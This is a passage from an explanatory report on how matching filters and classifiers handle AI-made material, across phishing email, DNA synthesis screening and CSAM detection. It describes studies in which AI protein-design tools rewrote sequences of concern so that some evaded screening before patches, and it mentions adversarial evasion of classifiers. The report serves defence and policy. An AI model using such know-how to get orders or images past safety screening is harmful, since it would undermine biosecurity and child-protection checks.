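| Legitimate mail classified as phishing | 398 | 215 |
| Share of spam recognised as spam | 29% | 25% |

If about a third of the emails were legitimate, 215 false alarms would be a false positive rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, someone who receives 50 legitimate emails a day would have one or two flagged as phishing. That may be acceptable for a warning label but not for deleting mail automatically.

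The test's design may account for part of the benefit from links and sender data. The researchers required the generated phishing emails to use deceptive or invented domain names, while the generated legitimate emails could use a company's real domain. Real phishing may come from a genuine account that a criminal has taken over, so the domain looks legitimate.

Gemini did poorly on spam for a simpler reason. The text of an email alone can't determine whether it is spam, because one person may have asked for the same advertisement that annoys another. DCC instead measures how many people received a message and lets each recipient say which bulk mail they want. A model that reads one email at a time has neither piece of information.

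Price is another reason to keep the older checks. In Heiding and colleagues' study, screening 1,000 emails with a language model cost $3 to $9, while a DCC lookup takes one exchange of about 150 bytes each way.

### What recurs when the wording doesn't

A phishing campaign consists of more than its text. Someone has to send the emails, and most victims have to be led to a page or persuaded to do something:

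| What a campaign may reuse | How a filter can use it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Links and domain names | Compare them with addresses that people have reported | Some emails contain no link |
| Hosting | Treat new pages on a server with a bad record as suspicious | Harmless sites may share the server |
| Sending servers and sender names | Check them against earlier complaints | Criminals also use other people's accounts |
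| Page templates | Compare a page's code or appearance with known phishing pages | A model can write a new page |
| The request to the victim | Recognise what the email asks for, however it is worded | Honest senders make the same requests |

Some spam filters match known addresses instead of known messages, which is still known-item matching. *Profiler* reports that Gmail compares links in incoming mail with ones Google has already flagged. DCC software can check both links and sending servers against blocklists. Mail services can also check whether a domain's owner authorised the server that sent a message.

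Criminals have a financial reason to reuse domains. Filters learn to block overused domains, and Heiding and colleagues estimate that replacing them costs about one cent per email. This cost is low because many emails share each domain. A domain typically costs several dollars a year, so buying one for every recipient would cost more than the average email earns, which is $1.72 even at the researchers' most favourable click rate for fully automated phishing. Free hosting and hijacked websites reduce the need to reuse domains, but a criminal still has to find or set up each site.

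Czybik and colleagues gave every email a different text but used a small set of invented senders. They note that a filter could have recognised the campaign by the senders' names. As with any list, someone would first have to notice the pattern.

The requests also vary much less than the wording. Toth and colleagues sorted emails by whether they asked the reader to follow a link, open an attachment or reply, with a fourth category for unclear cases. An AI model agreed with human experts on 97 of 99 emails in all five attempts. The request alone isn't enough to identify phishing, since a real bank also asks customers to follow links. It is useful when combined with other evidence, such as a message that claims to come from the bank but links to a domain registered yesterday.

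Analysts see this repetition in practice. Kopriva (2026) wrote in *"Comment stuffing" in an HTML phishing attachment* that most phishing samples "tend to blend into one another" because the same few techniques keep reappearing. The article was written in July for the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring group. Even the unusual attachment that prompted it contained an ordinary fake SharePoint login page. However, Kopriva was describing messages that basic filters had caught, which are the most likely to resemble earlier ones. The observation shows that much phishing remains repetitive, but not how much original phishing gets through.

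Original phishing messages may cause most of the harm. Czybik and colleagues cite figures from the security company Barracuda Networks showing that personalised phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. A filter could therefore stop nearly all phishing emails and still miss most of the attacks that lead to a breach. The 0.1% share reflects a time when personalising an email took a person half an hour, and it is likely to rise now that a generative model can do the same work for a few cents.

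## Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences

AI design tools can now rewrite a protein's sequence, much as a language model rewords a scam email. An order for synthetic DNA that encodes the rewritten protein may then match nothing on a list of sequences of concern.

### DNA, proteins and the companies that make DNA

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell uses as instructions for making a protein. The cell reads the gene three letters at a time. Nearly every triplet stands for one of 20 amino acids, which the cell joins into a chain. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Proteins digest food, carry oxygen and fight infection, but a few, such as those in snake venom, are poisonous.

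Researchers used to copy genes out of living organisms. Now they can send a sequence to a synthesis company, which builds the DNA chemically and ships it. Some laboratories own benchtop machines that make DNA on site.

DNA synthesis services could supply a pathogen's genes to someone who has no sample of the pathogen. The danger became clear in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first screening software to private developers in the mid-2000s. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first infectious virus assembled from synthetic DNA cost more than $10 per nucleotide, and that the price has since fallen more than a thousandfold. It also cites an estimate that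 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that screens voluntarily, account for 80% of the world's DNA synthesis.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), concludes that laboratory skill remains a substantial barrier to using dangerous DNA and that AI has so far helped people more with computer work than with physical experiments. DNA synthesis turns a design on a computer into a physical substance, so it is a natural place for a check.

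### Three ways to compare sequences

Most screening software searches a large database for the sequence that best matches the order. It lines up the order with each sequence, allowing for gaps, and counts the positions that agree. The short protein sequences MKTLLV and MRTLIV, for example, agree at four of six positions, so they are 67% identical. The database contains harmless sequences as well as sequences of concern. If the best match is a sequence of concern, the software flags the order and an expert reviews it. If the best match is harmless, the order can go ahead.

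The software makes this comparison for proteins as well as DNA. Several DNA triplets can code for the same amino acid, so two genes with different sequences can produce identical proteins.

Best-match screening raises some false alarms because lists usually define danger by organism. Most of a dangerous bacterium's genes do routine jobs that its harmless relatives also need, but an order for one of those genes can still match the dangerous species. Chan and colleagues also write that it becomes harder to tell which sequence an order most resembles as biologists add more relatives of pathogens to the databases.

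SecureDNA, the free system that Baum and colleagues built, looks for short exact fragments instead:

1. Software cuts every controlled sequence into overlapping pieces of fixed length. With a length of four, ATGCCA would give ATGC, TGCC and GCCA. The real pieces are much longer.
2. It discards any piece that also occurs in a known harmless sequence.
3. It cuts each new order in the same way and looks for identical pieces.

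A match then means that the order contains something that, among recorded sequences, appears only in controlled ones. The developers say this makes expert review of matches unnecessary. They ran the system on 67 million nucleotides of DNA from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China, and report that it raised very few false alarms.

SecureDNA also compares the fragments in coded form, because customers may regard their orders as trade secrets and the list could help someone evade screening. DNA has only four letters, so an outsider could reverse an ordinary cryptographic hash by hashing every possible short fragment and looking up the results. SecureDNA therefore adds a secret key, which it splits among several servers so that no server holds the whole key.

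To build a statistical profile of a protein family, software lines up the known members and records how often each amino acid occurs at each position. At some positions the amino acid hardly varies, usually because the protein needs that one to fold or function.

The calculation resembles the one in a naive Bayesian spam filter. Suppose that 90% of a toxin family has the amino acid cysteine at a certain position, compared with 2% of proteins generally. Finding cysteine there multiplies the odds that a protein belongs to the family by 45. Two such positions, treated as independent, multiply the odds by about 2,000. A protein can therefore differ from every known member at most of its positions and still score highly. Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues (2026) note in *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* that the method needs carefully maintained profiles and experts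 to interpret the results.

### Why resemblance usually indicates function

Screeners mostly infer what a protein does from how closely its sequence resembles known sequences. In nature, close resemblance is good evidence of shared function, because proteins that do the same job in different species often descend from the same ancestral protein, and natural selection removes most of the changes that would stop them working.

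The reverse inference, that proteins with dissimilar sequences do different jobs, is weaker. Two proteins can do the same job with different sequences, and design software can search among sequences that never evolved. Chan and colleagues give two harmless examples that worked in the laboratory. An AI model called ProGen designed versions of lysozyme, an enzyme that attacks bacteria. Some were as efficient as natural lysozymes despite sharing less than a third of their sequence. Another model, ESM3, produced a glowing protein only 58% identical to its closest known relative.

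### Testing redesigned proteins

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, October 2025) reports how well screening tools detected AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. The team, led by Microsoft researchers, used open-source design software to rewrite the sequences of known proteins of concern, aiming to keep each protein's shape. They then used other software to predict how each variant would fold. They considered a variant more likely to work if its predicted shape was close to the original's and the prediction had reasonably high confidence.

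The researchers ran the variants through screening tools that DNA companies use. Thousands passed undetected, though some tools performed better than others. The researchers helped fix the problem before publishing. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of the work on co-author Eric Horvitz's website, they worked with four synthesis companies to test the tools and develop patches.

An earlier version of the paper, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues' *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports that after patching, the tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that were more likely to work. Some tools may have detected a smaller share than this average, which matters because a customer's order normally goes through only the tool that their supplier uses.

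The researchers ran the whole test on computers and did not make the hazardous proteins, so neither the variants that passed before the patches nor the 3% that passed afterwards are known to be harmful. A predicted shape is imperfect evidence of function, because a small error at the site responsible for a protein's function can disable it while barely changing the overall fold. The prediction could also wrongly rule out variants that would have worked.

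### Short pieces of redesigned proteins

Customers often order DNA in pieces, and a short piece gives the software less to compare. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues examined this problem in a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (July 2026). They took 5,505 sequences of concern, nearly all redesigned, and 1,036 harmless controls. They cut the corresponding DNA into about 870,000 pieces of various lengths and ran the pieces through four patched tools. If a tool flagged any piece of a sequence at a given length, they counted the whole sequence as flagged.

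They scored each tool with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines both kinds of error in one number. Let TP be the hazardous sequences that a tool flags, FN the hazardous ones it misses, FP the harmless ones it flags, and TN the harmless ones it clears. Then

score = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

A perfect tool scores 1, one that does no better than guessing scores about 0, and one that gets every sequence wrong scores −1. On pieces of 50 nucleotides, the four tools scored from roughly 0.5 to 0.8.

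These scores are not percentages of hazards caught. The invented results below use the study's 5,505 hazardous and 1,036 harmless sequences:

| Hazardous sequences flagged | Harmless sequences flagged | Score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 10% | 0.8 |
| 70% | 2% | 0.5 |
| 98% | 60% | 0.5 |

The last two tools have the same score, although one misses nearly a third of the hazards and the other flags most of the harmless sequences. Both faults appeared in the actual test, where one supplier's original tool missed many short hazardous pieces and another's raised too many false alarms at every length. Newer versions of both tools did better. The other two tools handled 50-nucleotide pieces about as well as complete sequences without further changes.

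Flagging a sequence when any piece of it matches makes hazards easier to catch but increases false alarms. If a tool wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pieces at random, a harmless sequence cut into 20 pieces would have an 18% chance of being flagged.

The mixture of sequences also affects the score. Hazardous sequences made up 84% of the test but would make up a tiny fraction of a supplier's orders. If one order in 10,000 were hazardous, the tool in the first row of the table would flag about 1,050 harmless orders for each hazardous one. The real ratio should be lower, because 980 of the 1,036 controls were computer-generated sequences, which are probably harder to clear than the ordinary genes that most customers buy.

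The test was easier in one respect because the researchers used redesigned hazardous sequences that most of the tools had already flagged at full length. The results therefore show how well the tools detect such sequences after they are cut, but not how often the tools miss redesigned proteins in general. The team withholds the sequences and detailed results from the public, but researchers can apply for access.

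### Do the redesigned proteins work?

In *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) redesigned harmless stand-in proteins by computer and tested them in the laboratory. According to a summary by Wittmann and colleagues, the results suggest that the design tools may not be good enough to produce proteins that both keep their function and differ enough from the originals to escape patched screening.

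This is more reassuring than a high detection rate alone. An attacker needs a variant that still works but differs enough from the original to escape screening, and the laboratory evidence suggests that the tools tested in 2025 rarely produced one.

Tests on harmless stand-ins can't show how every toxin would respond to redesign, though. Some proteins tolerate it far better than others, as the successful lysozymes illustrate. Design software has also continued to improve, and Wittmann and colleagues expect this to make screening based on resemblance less effective. The reassuring results apply only to patched tools, not to suppliers that run older screening software or none.

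### Adding predicted variants to the list

SecureDNA's list includes predicted variants of fragments of controlled sequences. For each fragment, software generates up to 10 million versions with a few letters changed and keeps those it predicts would still work to some degree. It then removes any that occur in known harmless sequences. The system chooses the fragments partly at random and keeps them secret, because knowing them would help someone evade the list.

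If the list of dangerous sequences also includes variants that software predicts would work, exact matching can catch sequences that don't occur in nature, and an attacker can't easily tell which changes the list covers. This approach still depends on the software's predictions, and it mainly covers sequences close to the originals.

A complete list is impossible because there are far too many sequences to store, even counting only those that work. A fairly short protein of 75 amino acids has 20<sup>75</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>97</sup>, possible sequences. Abel and colleagues cite an experiment suggesting that fewer than one in 10<sup>11</sup> sequences may perform even a simple binding task. If the share were exactly one in 10<sup>11</sup>, about 4 × 10<sup>86</sup> of the 75-amino-acid sequences would work, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

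### Predicting function directly

The alternative is to estimate what an ordered protein would do, whether or not it resembles anything on a list. In May 2026, Abel and colleagues, who include screening-tool developers, synthesis company staff and government scientists, proposed a way to start doing this.

They argue that the rarity of working proteins makes prediction feasible, but not listing. A protein has to fold into a stable shape or a useful flexible one. To cut or bind another molecule, it also needs the right amino acids in the right places. These requirements leave patterns in known proteins, and there is growing evidence that large models trained on protein sequences learn some of them. Such a model might represent two proteins with the same function similarly even if their sequences differ greatly.

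Screening also needs less than a complete theory of protein function. A biologist who finds an unknown protein wants to know what it does, which could be almost anything. A screener only has to rule out a limited set of harmful functions. Abel and colleagues therefore suggest starting with small models that each look for one function, such as the ability to disable ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins. Each model would give one of three answers:

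- The protein almost certainly lacks the harmful function, so the order can proceed.
- The protein probably has it, so an expert reviews the order.
- The model isn't confident enough to rule it out, so an expert reviews the order.

Developers would train each model on known and computer-generated proteins that have the function, and on varied proteins that lack it. They would then test it on proteins from groups of organisms missing from the training data, and on synthetic proteins whose function a laboratory had measured.

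The proposal begins with toxins that damage cells, because scientists have studied them for decades and understand fairly well how their structure produces their effects. Proteins that viruses use to enter cells would come next. Functions that depend heavily on the infected host, such as suppressing its immune defences, would be added once there is better data.

Function prediction might also reduce false alarms. A model that screens for toxic activity would not flag a routine gene merely because it comes from a dangerous bacterium.

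Scientists have not agreed which functions, or combinations of functions, should trigger a flag. Most laboratory data cover natural proteins and their close variants, largely from a few well-studied organisms, so models have been trained on few examples like the unfamiliar sequences they would need to classify. Researchers also know little about where these models fail, or how well they would handle sequences designed to cause wrong predictions.

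False alarms could also add up. If a supplier ran 100 models and each independently flagged 0.1% of harmless orders, about 9.5% of harmless orders would need expert review. Abel and colleagues see this as a reason to eventually replace many specialised models with a few general ones that predict several properties.

Software can predict the shape of a complete protein and compare it with the shapes of known toxins, but short orders contain too little of a protein to show how the whole would fold. A 50-nucleotide piece, for example, encodes only about 16 amino acids. Wittmann and colleagues say nobody knows whether such a piece could reveal the function of a heavily redesigned protein. They expect screeners would also need evidence about the customer and related orders.

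Training data that show which changes preserve a toxin's effects would help attackers as well as screeners. Abel and colleagues propose starting with toxins that the open literature already covers thoroughly. For more sensitive functions, they propose that secure laboratories hold the data, and that suppliers either receive only the finished models or send orders to a service that runs them.

Abel and colleagues think the early stages are achievable with current methods, and some screening tools already include elements of function prediction. But according to Wittmann and colleagues, no system that predicts function or considers wider context in this way was ready for routine use by July 2026. Nobody has therefore measured how such a system would perform on a company's real orders.

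### CRC-Screen

One experimental system avoids predicting function from the sequence by reading what people have written about the protein. Hasan (2026), in *CRC-Screen*, combined three measurements:

- how many short pieces the protein shares with known toxins
- how hazardous five language models from different companies judge the protein to be after reading its database entry, with the highest and lowest scores dropped
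- how close the meaning of that entry is to entries for known toxins, according to a text-comparison model

A formula combines the measurements into one score. None of the measurements can have a negative weight, so stronger evidence of danger never lowers the score.

Hasan set the threshold for flagging with a method called conformal risk control. The system sets aside *n* known toxins and tries out thresholds on them. To aim for a miss rate of at most α, it picks the highest threshold for which

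(toxins missed + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

With 55 toxins and a target miss rate of 5%, the threshold can miss at most one toxin. Even with no misses, the left side is 1/56, or about 1.8%, so 55 toxins can't support a stricter target than that. A 0.1% target would require at least 999 toxins.

The test used 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins from the public database UniProt. In each of ten rounds, Hasan held back all the toxins from one biological family, such as a group of vipers or spiders, and tested the system on them. Overall, the system flagged all 138 toxins tested and wrongly flagged one of the 276 harmless proteins tested, about 0.4%.

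If those 138 toxins were a random sample of the toxins a supplier might encounter, the result would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 2%. The result is much less informative about individual families, since the smallest contributed only five toxins.

The formal guarantee is far weaker than the observed result. Conformal risk control assumes that new items resemble those used to set the threshold, but the held-back families were deliberately different. Allowing for this difference raised the ceiling on the expected miss rate from 5% to between 24% and 49%, depending on the family. Hasan estimated the allowance only roughly, so even these ceilings may not hold.

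When Hasan used sequence similarity alone, the system flagged every harmless protein. Similarity couldn't separate an unfamiliar toxin family from harmless proteins, so the threshold had to be set low enough to flag them all. This illustrates how poorly matching works on unfamiliar families, but it doesn't measure the error rate of commercial screening, because Hasan deliberately used a very simple similarity measure and had no company's system to compare it with.

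The reliance on database entries is a more serious limitation. An entry gives a protein's name, source organism, keywords and known function, and Hasan used the database's "toxin" keyword to decide which proteins counted as hazardous. The language models were therefore given descriptions written by experts who already knew what the proteins did. A newly designed protein has no such entry, and a customer who wants to hide its purpose could write a misleading description. Hasan did not test either case. CRC-Screen may help with known proteins that are missing from a supplier's hazard list, but the result doesn't show that software can recognise a new toxin from its sequence.

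### Rules on screening

In the United States, screening began as a voluntary practice. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the health department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR), describes the department's guidance. The guidance recommends that suppliers check whether customers who order sequences of concern are legitimate, and that makers of benchtop machines screen sequences too.

In April 2024 the White House went further and made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from suppliers that followed the framework. Screening tools were to detect sequences of concern in stretches of 200 nucleotides or more, and that minimum was planned to drop to 50 in October 2026.

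That change did not take effect on schedule. In May 2025 an executive order told agencies to revise or replace the framework, but the replacement did not appear until November 5, 2026. It keeps the 50-nucleotide standard but phases in its requirements, which will be in full force in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security.

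The new policy is stricter than the old one. Suppliers to federally funded researchers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. NIST will also test screeners and suppliers by trying to get past them, which should provide better evidence than a company's own assurances.

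The policy doesn't cover laboratories, companies or individuals that spend only private money. Suppliers can screen everyone, but nothing requires them to. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Science, quotes experts who welcomed the policy but pointed to other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, one of SecureDNA's developers, thought the length threshold still left room for evasion. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules for benchtop machines don't cover the many already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted whether NIST would get enough money to do the work in time.

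Congress could extend screening to all buyers. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen orders, with audits and adversarial testing, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). In mid-November, NTI was still urging Congress to pass such a law, which it wants to authorise NIST to test screening software on AI-designed sequences.

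Britain published screening guidance for suppliers and customers in 2024, but Kato and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that Britain's rules specific to DNA synthesis were still developing. The European Union had no fully harmonised screening requirement at that point, though export controls and laboratory safety rules cover parts of the problem. The European Commission has proposed a Biotech Act, which Abel and colleagues cite among recent policies that strengthen the case for screening by function.

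No binding global standard exists for screening DNA orders, so the checks on an order can depend on where the customer places it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could still raise standards abroad, because foreign suppliers that want to sell in the United States would have a financial reason to screen.

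## Classifiers that judge what an item is

A classifier is a trained model that scores how likely an item is to belong to a harmful category. It doesn't need a list of known items, so it can flag a harmful picture the first time anyone uploads it. Phishing detectors and models that predict a protein's function are classifiers too. The law restricts who may train and test classifiers for CSAM, which makes their accuracy unusually hard to check.

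### From labelled examples to a flag

In *Detecting sexually explicit content*, Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024) describe a prototype they built with Dyżurnet, a Polish hotline for illegal online material. The prototype judges only whether an image is sexually explicit. A complete CSAM detector would also include a model that estimates the age of the people shown.

1. Hotline staff labelled 7,688 images. About 29% showed sexual activity, 35% showed sexual posing and 36% showed neither.
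2. A neural network, which had already trained on everyday photographs, turned each image into three probabilities, one for each category. Training software compared these with the label and adjusted the network to reduce its error. The basic error measure is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the correct category. It is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and 2.3 when *p* is 0.1, so confident mistakes count heavily.
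3. The researchers tested the network on images it had not trained on, holding back about a fifth in each of ten rounds. They had already removed near-copies. Otherwise the network could have scored well just by recognising another picture from the same series.
4. The prototype chose the most probable category. On a real service, the operator would normally set a threshold, and the software would flag every image that scores above it.
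5. A person reviews the flagged image. This matters more than it does with matching, because nobody has judged the image before.

The best version of the prototype classified 90.17% of the images correctly as explicit or not.

### Why classifiers recognise new items and make mistakes

During training, a network develops features, internal measurements that help separate the categories. A perceptual hash mainly records a picture's layout, but these features can respond to bodies and poses, which recur in pictures with very different layouts. Harmful images therefore tend to score higher than harmless ones, even when all the images are new. A well-placed threshold can catch most of the harmful images and only a small share of the harmless ones, which loosening the threshold for known-item matching can't do.

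However, training strengthens any feature that helps classify the labelled examples, whether or not it has anything to do with abuse. An early version of the Polish prototype wrongly flagged ordinary photographs of people with food near their mouths, scenes with a bed, and some close-ups of hands. These details were presumably more common in the explicit training images than in the neutral ones. Training the network first on ordinary photographs and adult pornography raised accuracy only from 89.57% to 90.17%.

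Other mistakes happen because the judgement itself is difficult. Of the 2,770 test images that were not explicit, 1,206 contained nudity or mild erotic content. Telling sexual posing from innocent nudity can depend on small details.

Recognising children is also error-prone. CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre, describes an evaluation of more than twenty methods for finding images of children in AI training data, which detected about 94% of them. If an age model recognised 94% of children, another model recognised 90% of explicit images, and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch about 85% of CSAM. Combining them also reduces false alarms, since both models would have to flag a harmless picture.

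### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a platform screens 10 million images, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags 900 harmful images and 9,999 harmless ones. Its precision is 900 out of 10,899, or about 8%. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each flagged image would need about 91 hours, including about 83 hours on harmless images.

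A flag from this classifier is still strong evidence. Before the scan, the odds that a given image was harmful were 1 to 9,999. The classifier is 900 times as likely to flag a harmful image as a harmless one (90% divided by 0.1%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 900, to about 1 to 11. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier would have to be about 10,000 times as likely to flag a harmful image as a harmless one.

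The operator can change these results by moving the threshold. The table uses invented error rates for the same 10 million images:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful images flagged | Harmless images flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 60% | 0.001% | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| Loose | 98% | 1% | 980 | 99,990 | 1% |

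Moving from the strict setting to the middle one finds 300 more harmful images and adds about 33 false alarms for each of them. Moving from the middle setting to the loose one finds only 80 more and adds more than 1,100 false alarms for each.

The best setting for a classifier depends on what happens after it flags something. *Short Text Classification Approach to Identify Child Sexual Exploitation Material* (2020) describes a tool that helps police find abuse files by their names. Its designers put recall first because they considered a missed file worse than a false alarm. A platform that suspends accounts has more reason to want high precision. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) discusses a system that finds half of abusive accounts when set so that 95% of its flags are correct. According to the paper, classifiers for child sexual abuse probably couldn't match that,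 and a large platform would probably want a precision of around 99%, which would lower recall further.

A platform can also scan only where harmful images are more common. Google ran classifiers for new CSAM on its Drive storage service only after it had flagged an account as suspicious, according to *Periodic reporting series on CSEA and sexual extortion* (2025), a report from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. Suppose that suspicious accounts hold 100,000 of the 10 million images in the example, including 500 of the 1,000 harmful ones. At the middle setting, the classifier would flag 450 harmful images and about 100 harmless ones, so precision would rise from 8% to 82%. But the platform would never scan the other 500 harmful images, so recall over the whole service would fall to 45%.

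False alarms were central to a dispute over scanning private messages in the European Union. Academics who opposed the scanning warned in an open letter that checking a single app's messages would produce millions of errors a day. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection asked in its *EU academic letter response* how they could know this, since they also said that nobody had openly evaluated the technology. It added that critics had made the same prediction about PhotoDNA and had been wrong.

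The Centre's objection to the estimate is fair because the number of errors depends on a false positive rate that nobody had established. At 0.1%, a service would need to scan a billion harmless items a day to produce a million false alarms. The comparison with PhotoDNA is weaker. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* cites private tests that suggest PhotoDNA wrongly flags about one image in 50 billion when nobody is trying to fool it. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag harmless items 50 million times as often.

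### When the material changes

A classifier can fail because the items it screens differ from those it trained on, which is called distribution shift. Phishing detectors trained on older email had this problem with AI-written messages, and an image classifier could have it with images from a new generator. If the classifier relies on textures or lighting typical of older images, harmful images without them will score lower. The IWF's analysts have already noticed a change in how generated abuse images look.

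Classifiers can therefore detect new harmful items only if those items share features with old ones. When those features change, somebody has to find and label new examples before developers can retrain the model. Listing a new item involves a similar delay, though a few hundred new examples may help the classifier recognise many thousands of other images.

A platform may not notice that recall has dropped. Suppose a new generator becomes popular and the classifier's recall falls from 90% to 50%, with the false positive rate unchanged. The number of flags falls by less than 4%, from 10,899 to 10,499, because nearly all of them were false alarms. Reviewers confirm 500 images instead of 900, but the platform could mistake this for a drop in abusive uploads.

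To measure recall directly, the company would have to look for harmful images among those the software did not flag. A reviewer who checked 100,000 of these images, chosen at random, would expect to find about one harmful image if recall were 90% and about five if it were 50%. Chance could hide much of that difference.

Harmless material also changes, and false alarms could rise if ordinary users adopt a new generator whose pictures confuse the classifier. Doubling the false positive rate to 0.2% would reduce precision in the example from 8% to about 4%.

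Some people also alter harmful items deliberately to lower their scores. A change that a person would barely notice can affect the features a classifier uses. Companies respond by retraining their models and keeping the details secret. In its public report, eSafety withheld the specific warning signs that companies look for. This secrecy makes evasion harder but also prevents outsiders from checking how well the tools work.

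### Who may train and test a CSAM detector

Developers of malware detectors can collect malicious programs, share them and write new ones for testing. For CSAM, most of this is a crime. Kale and colleagues summarise who may do what, mainly from an American perspective:

| | Access CSAM | Access its fingerprints | Train a model on it | Generate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
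| AI companies | Generally no | Yes | Generally no | No |
| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Police | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

AI companies have some narrow exceptions. For example, they may be able to convert CSAM found on their own services into numerical descriptions and train a detector on those. Hotlines can also give other organisations limited, secure access to build detectors. Police have the broadest powers but may lack the money or technical skill to use them.

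Only hotline staff could see the illegal images, so the Polish researchers ran their software on an isolated server and received overall results. They suspected that some labels were wrong but couldn't check. They could examine their model's mistakes on legal photographs, which is how they learned about the food and the beds, but they couldn't look at the abuse images it missed.

Legal material is an imperfect substitute. Gutfeter and colleagues trained a model on adult pornography and then on the hotline's images, and it did worse on the hotline's images than a model that skipped the first step. They took this as a possible sign that the two kinds of material differ substantially.

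Another approach classifies file paths (folder and file names), which are legal to hold, instead of the images themselves. *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes models trained on more than a million paths from criminal investigations. The models reached accuracies of up to 97%, and their performance stayed stable when the researchers altered the paths to imitate evasion. But if a generated picture has an automatic file name, its path may contain nothing such a model can use.

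In other fields, researchers often compare detectors on a public benchmark, a shared set of test items with known answers. Kale and colleagues report that none exists for CSAM, because most people who downloaded the images would be committing a crime. Some members of the team work at Thorn, which supplies a CSAM classifier, so they know the problem firsthand. Without a common test, each developer measures accuracy on its own private collection, and one detector may appear better than another only because its test images were easier.

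A hotline could run a benchmark privately and publish only the scores. But offenders change their methods, so a fixed set of images would soon become outdated. To keep the set current, the hotline would need images from new generators. Under American law only the police may produce such images deliberately, so the hotline would have to wait until offenders' images reached it.

Britain is preparing an exception under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which, according to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, lets the government authorise organisations to test whether AI systems can produce CSAM. The scheme was not yet operating in November 2026, and the United States has no equivalent. It is meant for testing generators, so it may not allow anyone to use the resulting images to evaluate a detector.

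### Published error rates for unseen CSAM

No independent test of a deployed detector on previously unseen CSAM appears to be public. The nearest official source is the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which collects figures from companies. The table compares two of them with the Polish prototype:

| Detector | Who produced the figure | Result | Test items | Threshold |
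|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn's CSAM classifier | The vendor | 99% precision and a 0.1% false positive rate | Known and new CSAM; no other details given | One available setting; value not given |
| Tools used by the social app Yubo | The company | Moderators acted on 80% of flags in 2023 and 87% in 2024 | Flags for new CSAM and grooming on the live service | Not given |
| Prototype by Gutfeter and colleagues, not deployed | The researchers | 90.17% accuracy at recognising explicit content | 7,688 hotline images | Most probable category |

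Thorn's figure dates from 2021. The European Commission equates a precision of 99% with a false positive rate of 0.1%, but these are different measures. Both can be true only if at least 9% of the tested items were CSAM, and the share on ordinary services is far lower. If one image in 10,000 is harmful, a false positive rate of 0.1% gives a precision of at most 9%, even if the classifier catches every harmful image.

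Harmful images can be much rarer than that. Microsoft reported that it identified about 26,000 of the 9.6 billion items it processed in 2024 as CSAM, or 0.00027%. At that base rate, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 370 false alarms for each correct flag. Microsoft's figure leaves out any CSAM it failed to detect, but even if the true share were ten times as high, precision would be below 3%. A service could still achieve 99% precision with a much stricter threshold, but the Commission's report gives no recall figure to show how much new CSAM the classifier would then miss.

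Yubo's figures come from real use, so they are more informative about precision, but they may be a poor guide to performance on images. Only 742 of the 4,484 cases that Yubo identified in the EU in 2024 involved new CSAM, and the rest involved adults soliciting children. Elsewhere, the same report gives 87% as the result for detecting grooming in text. Yubo's figures also don't include recall.

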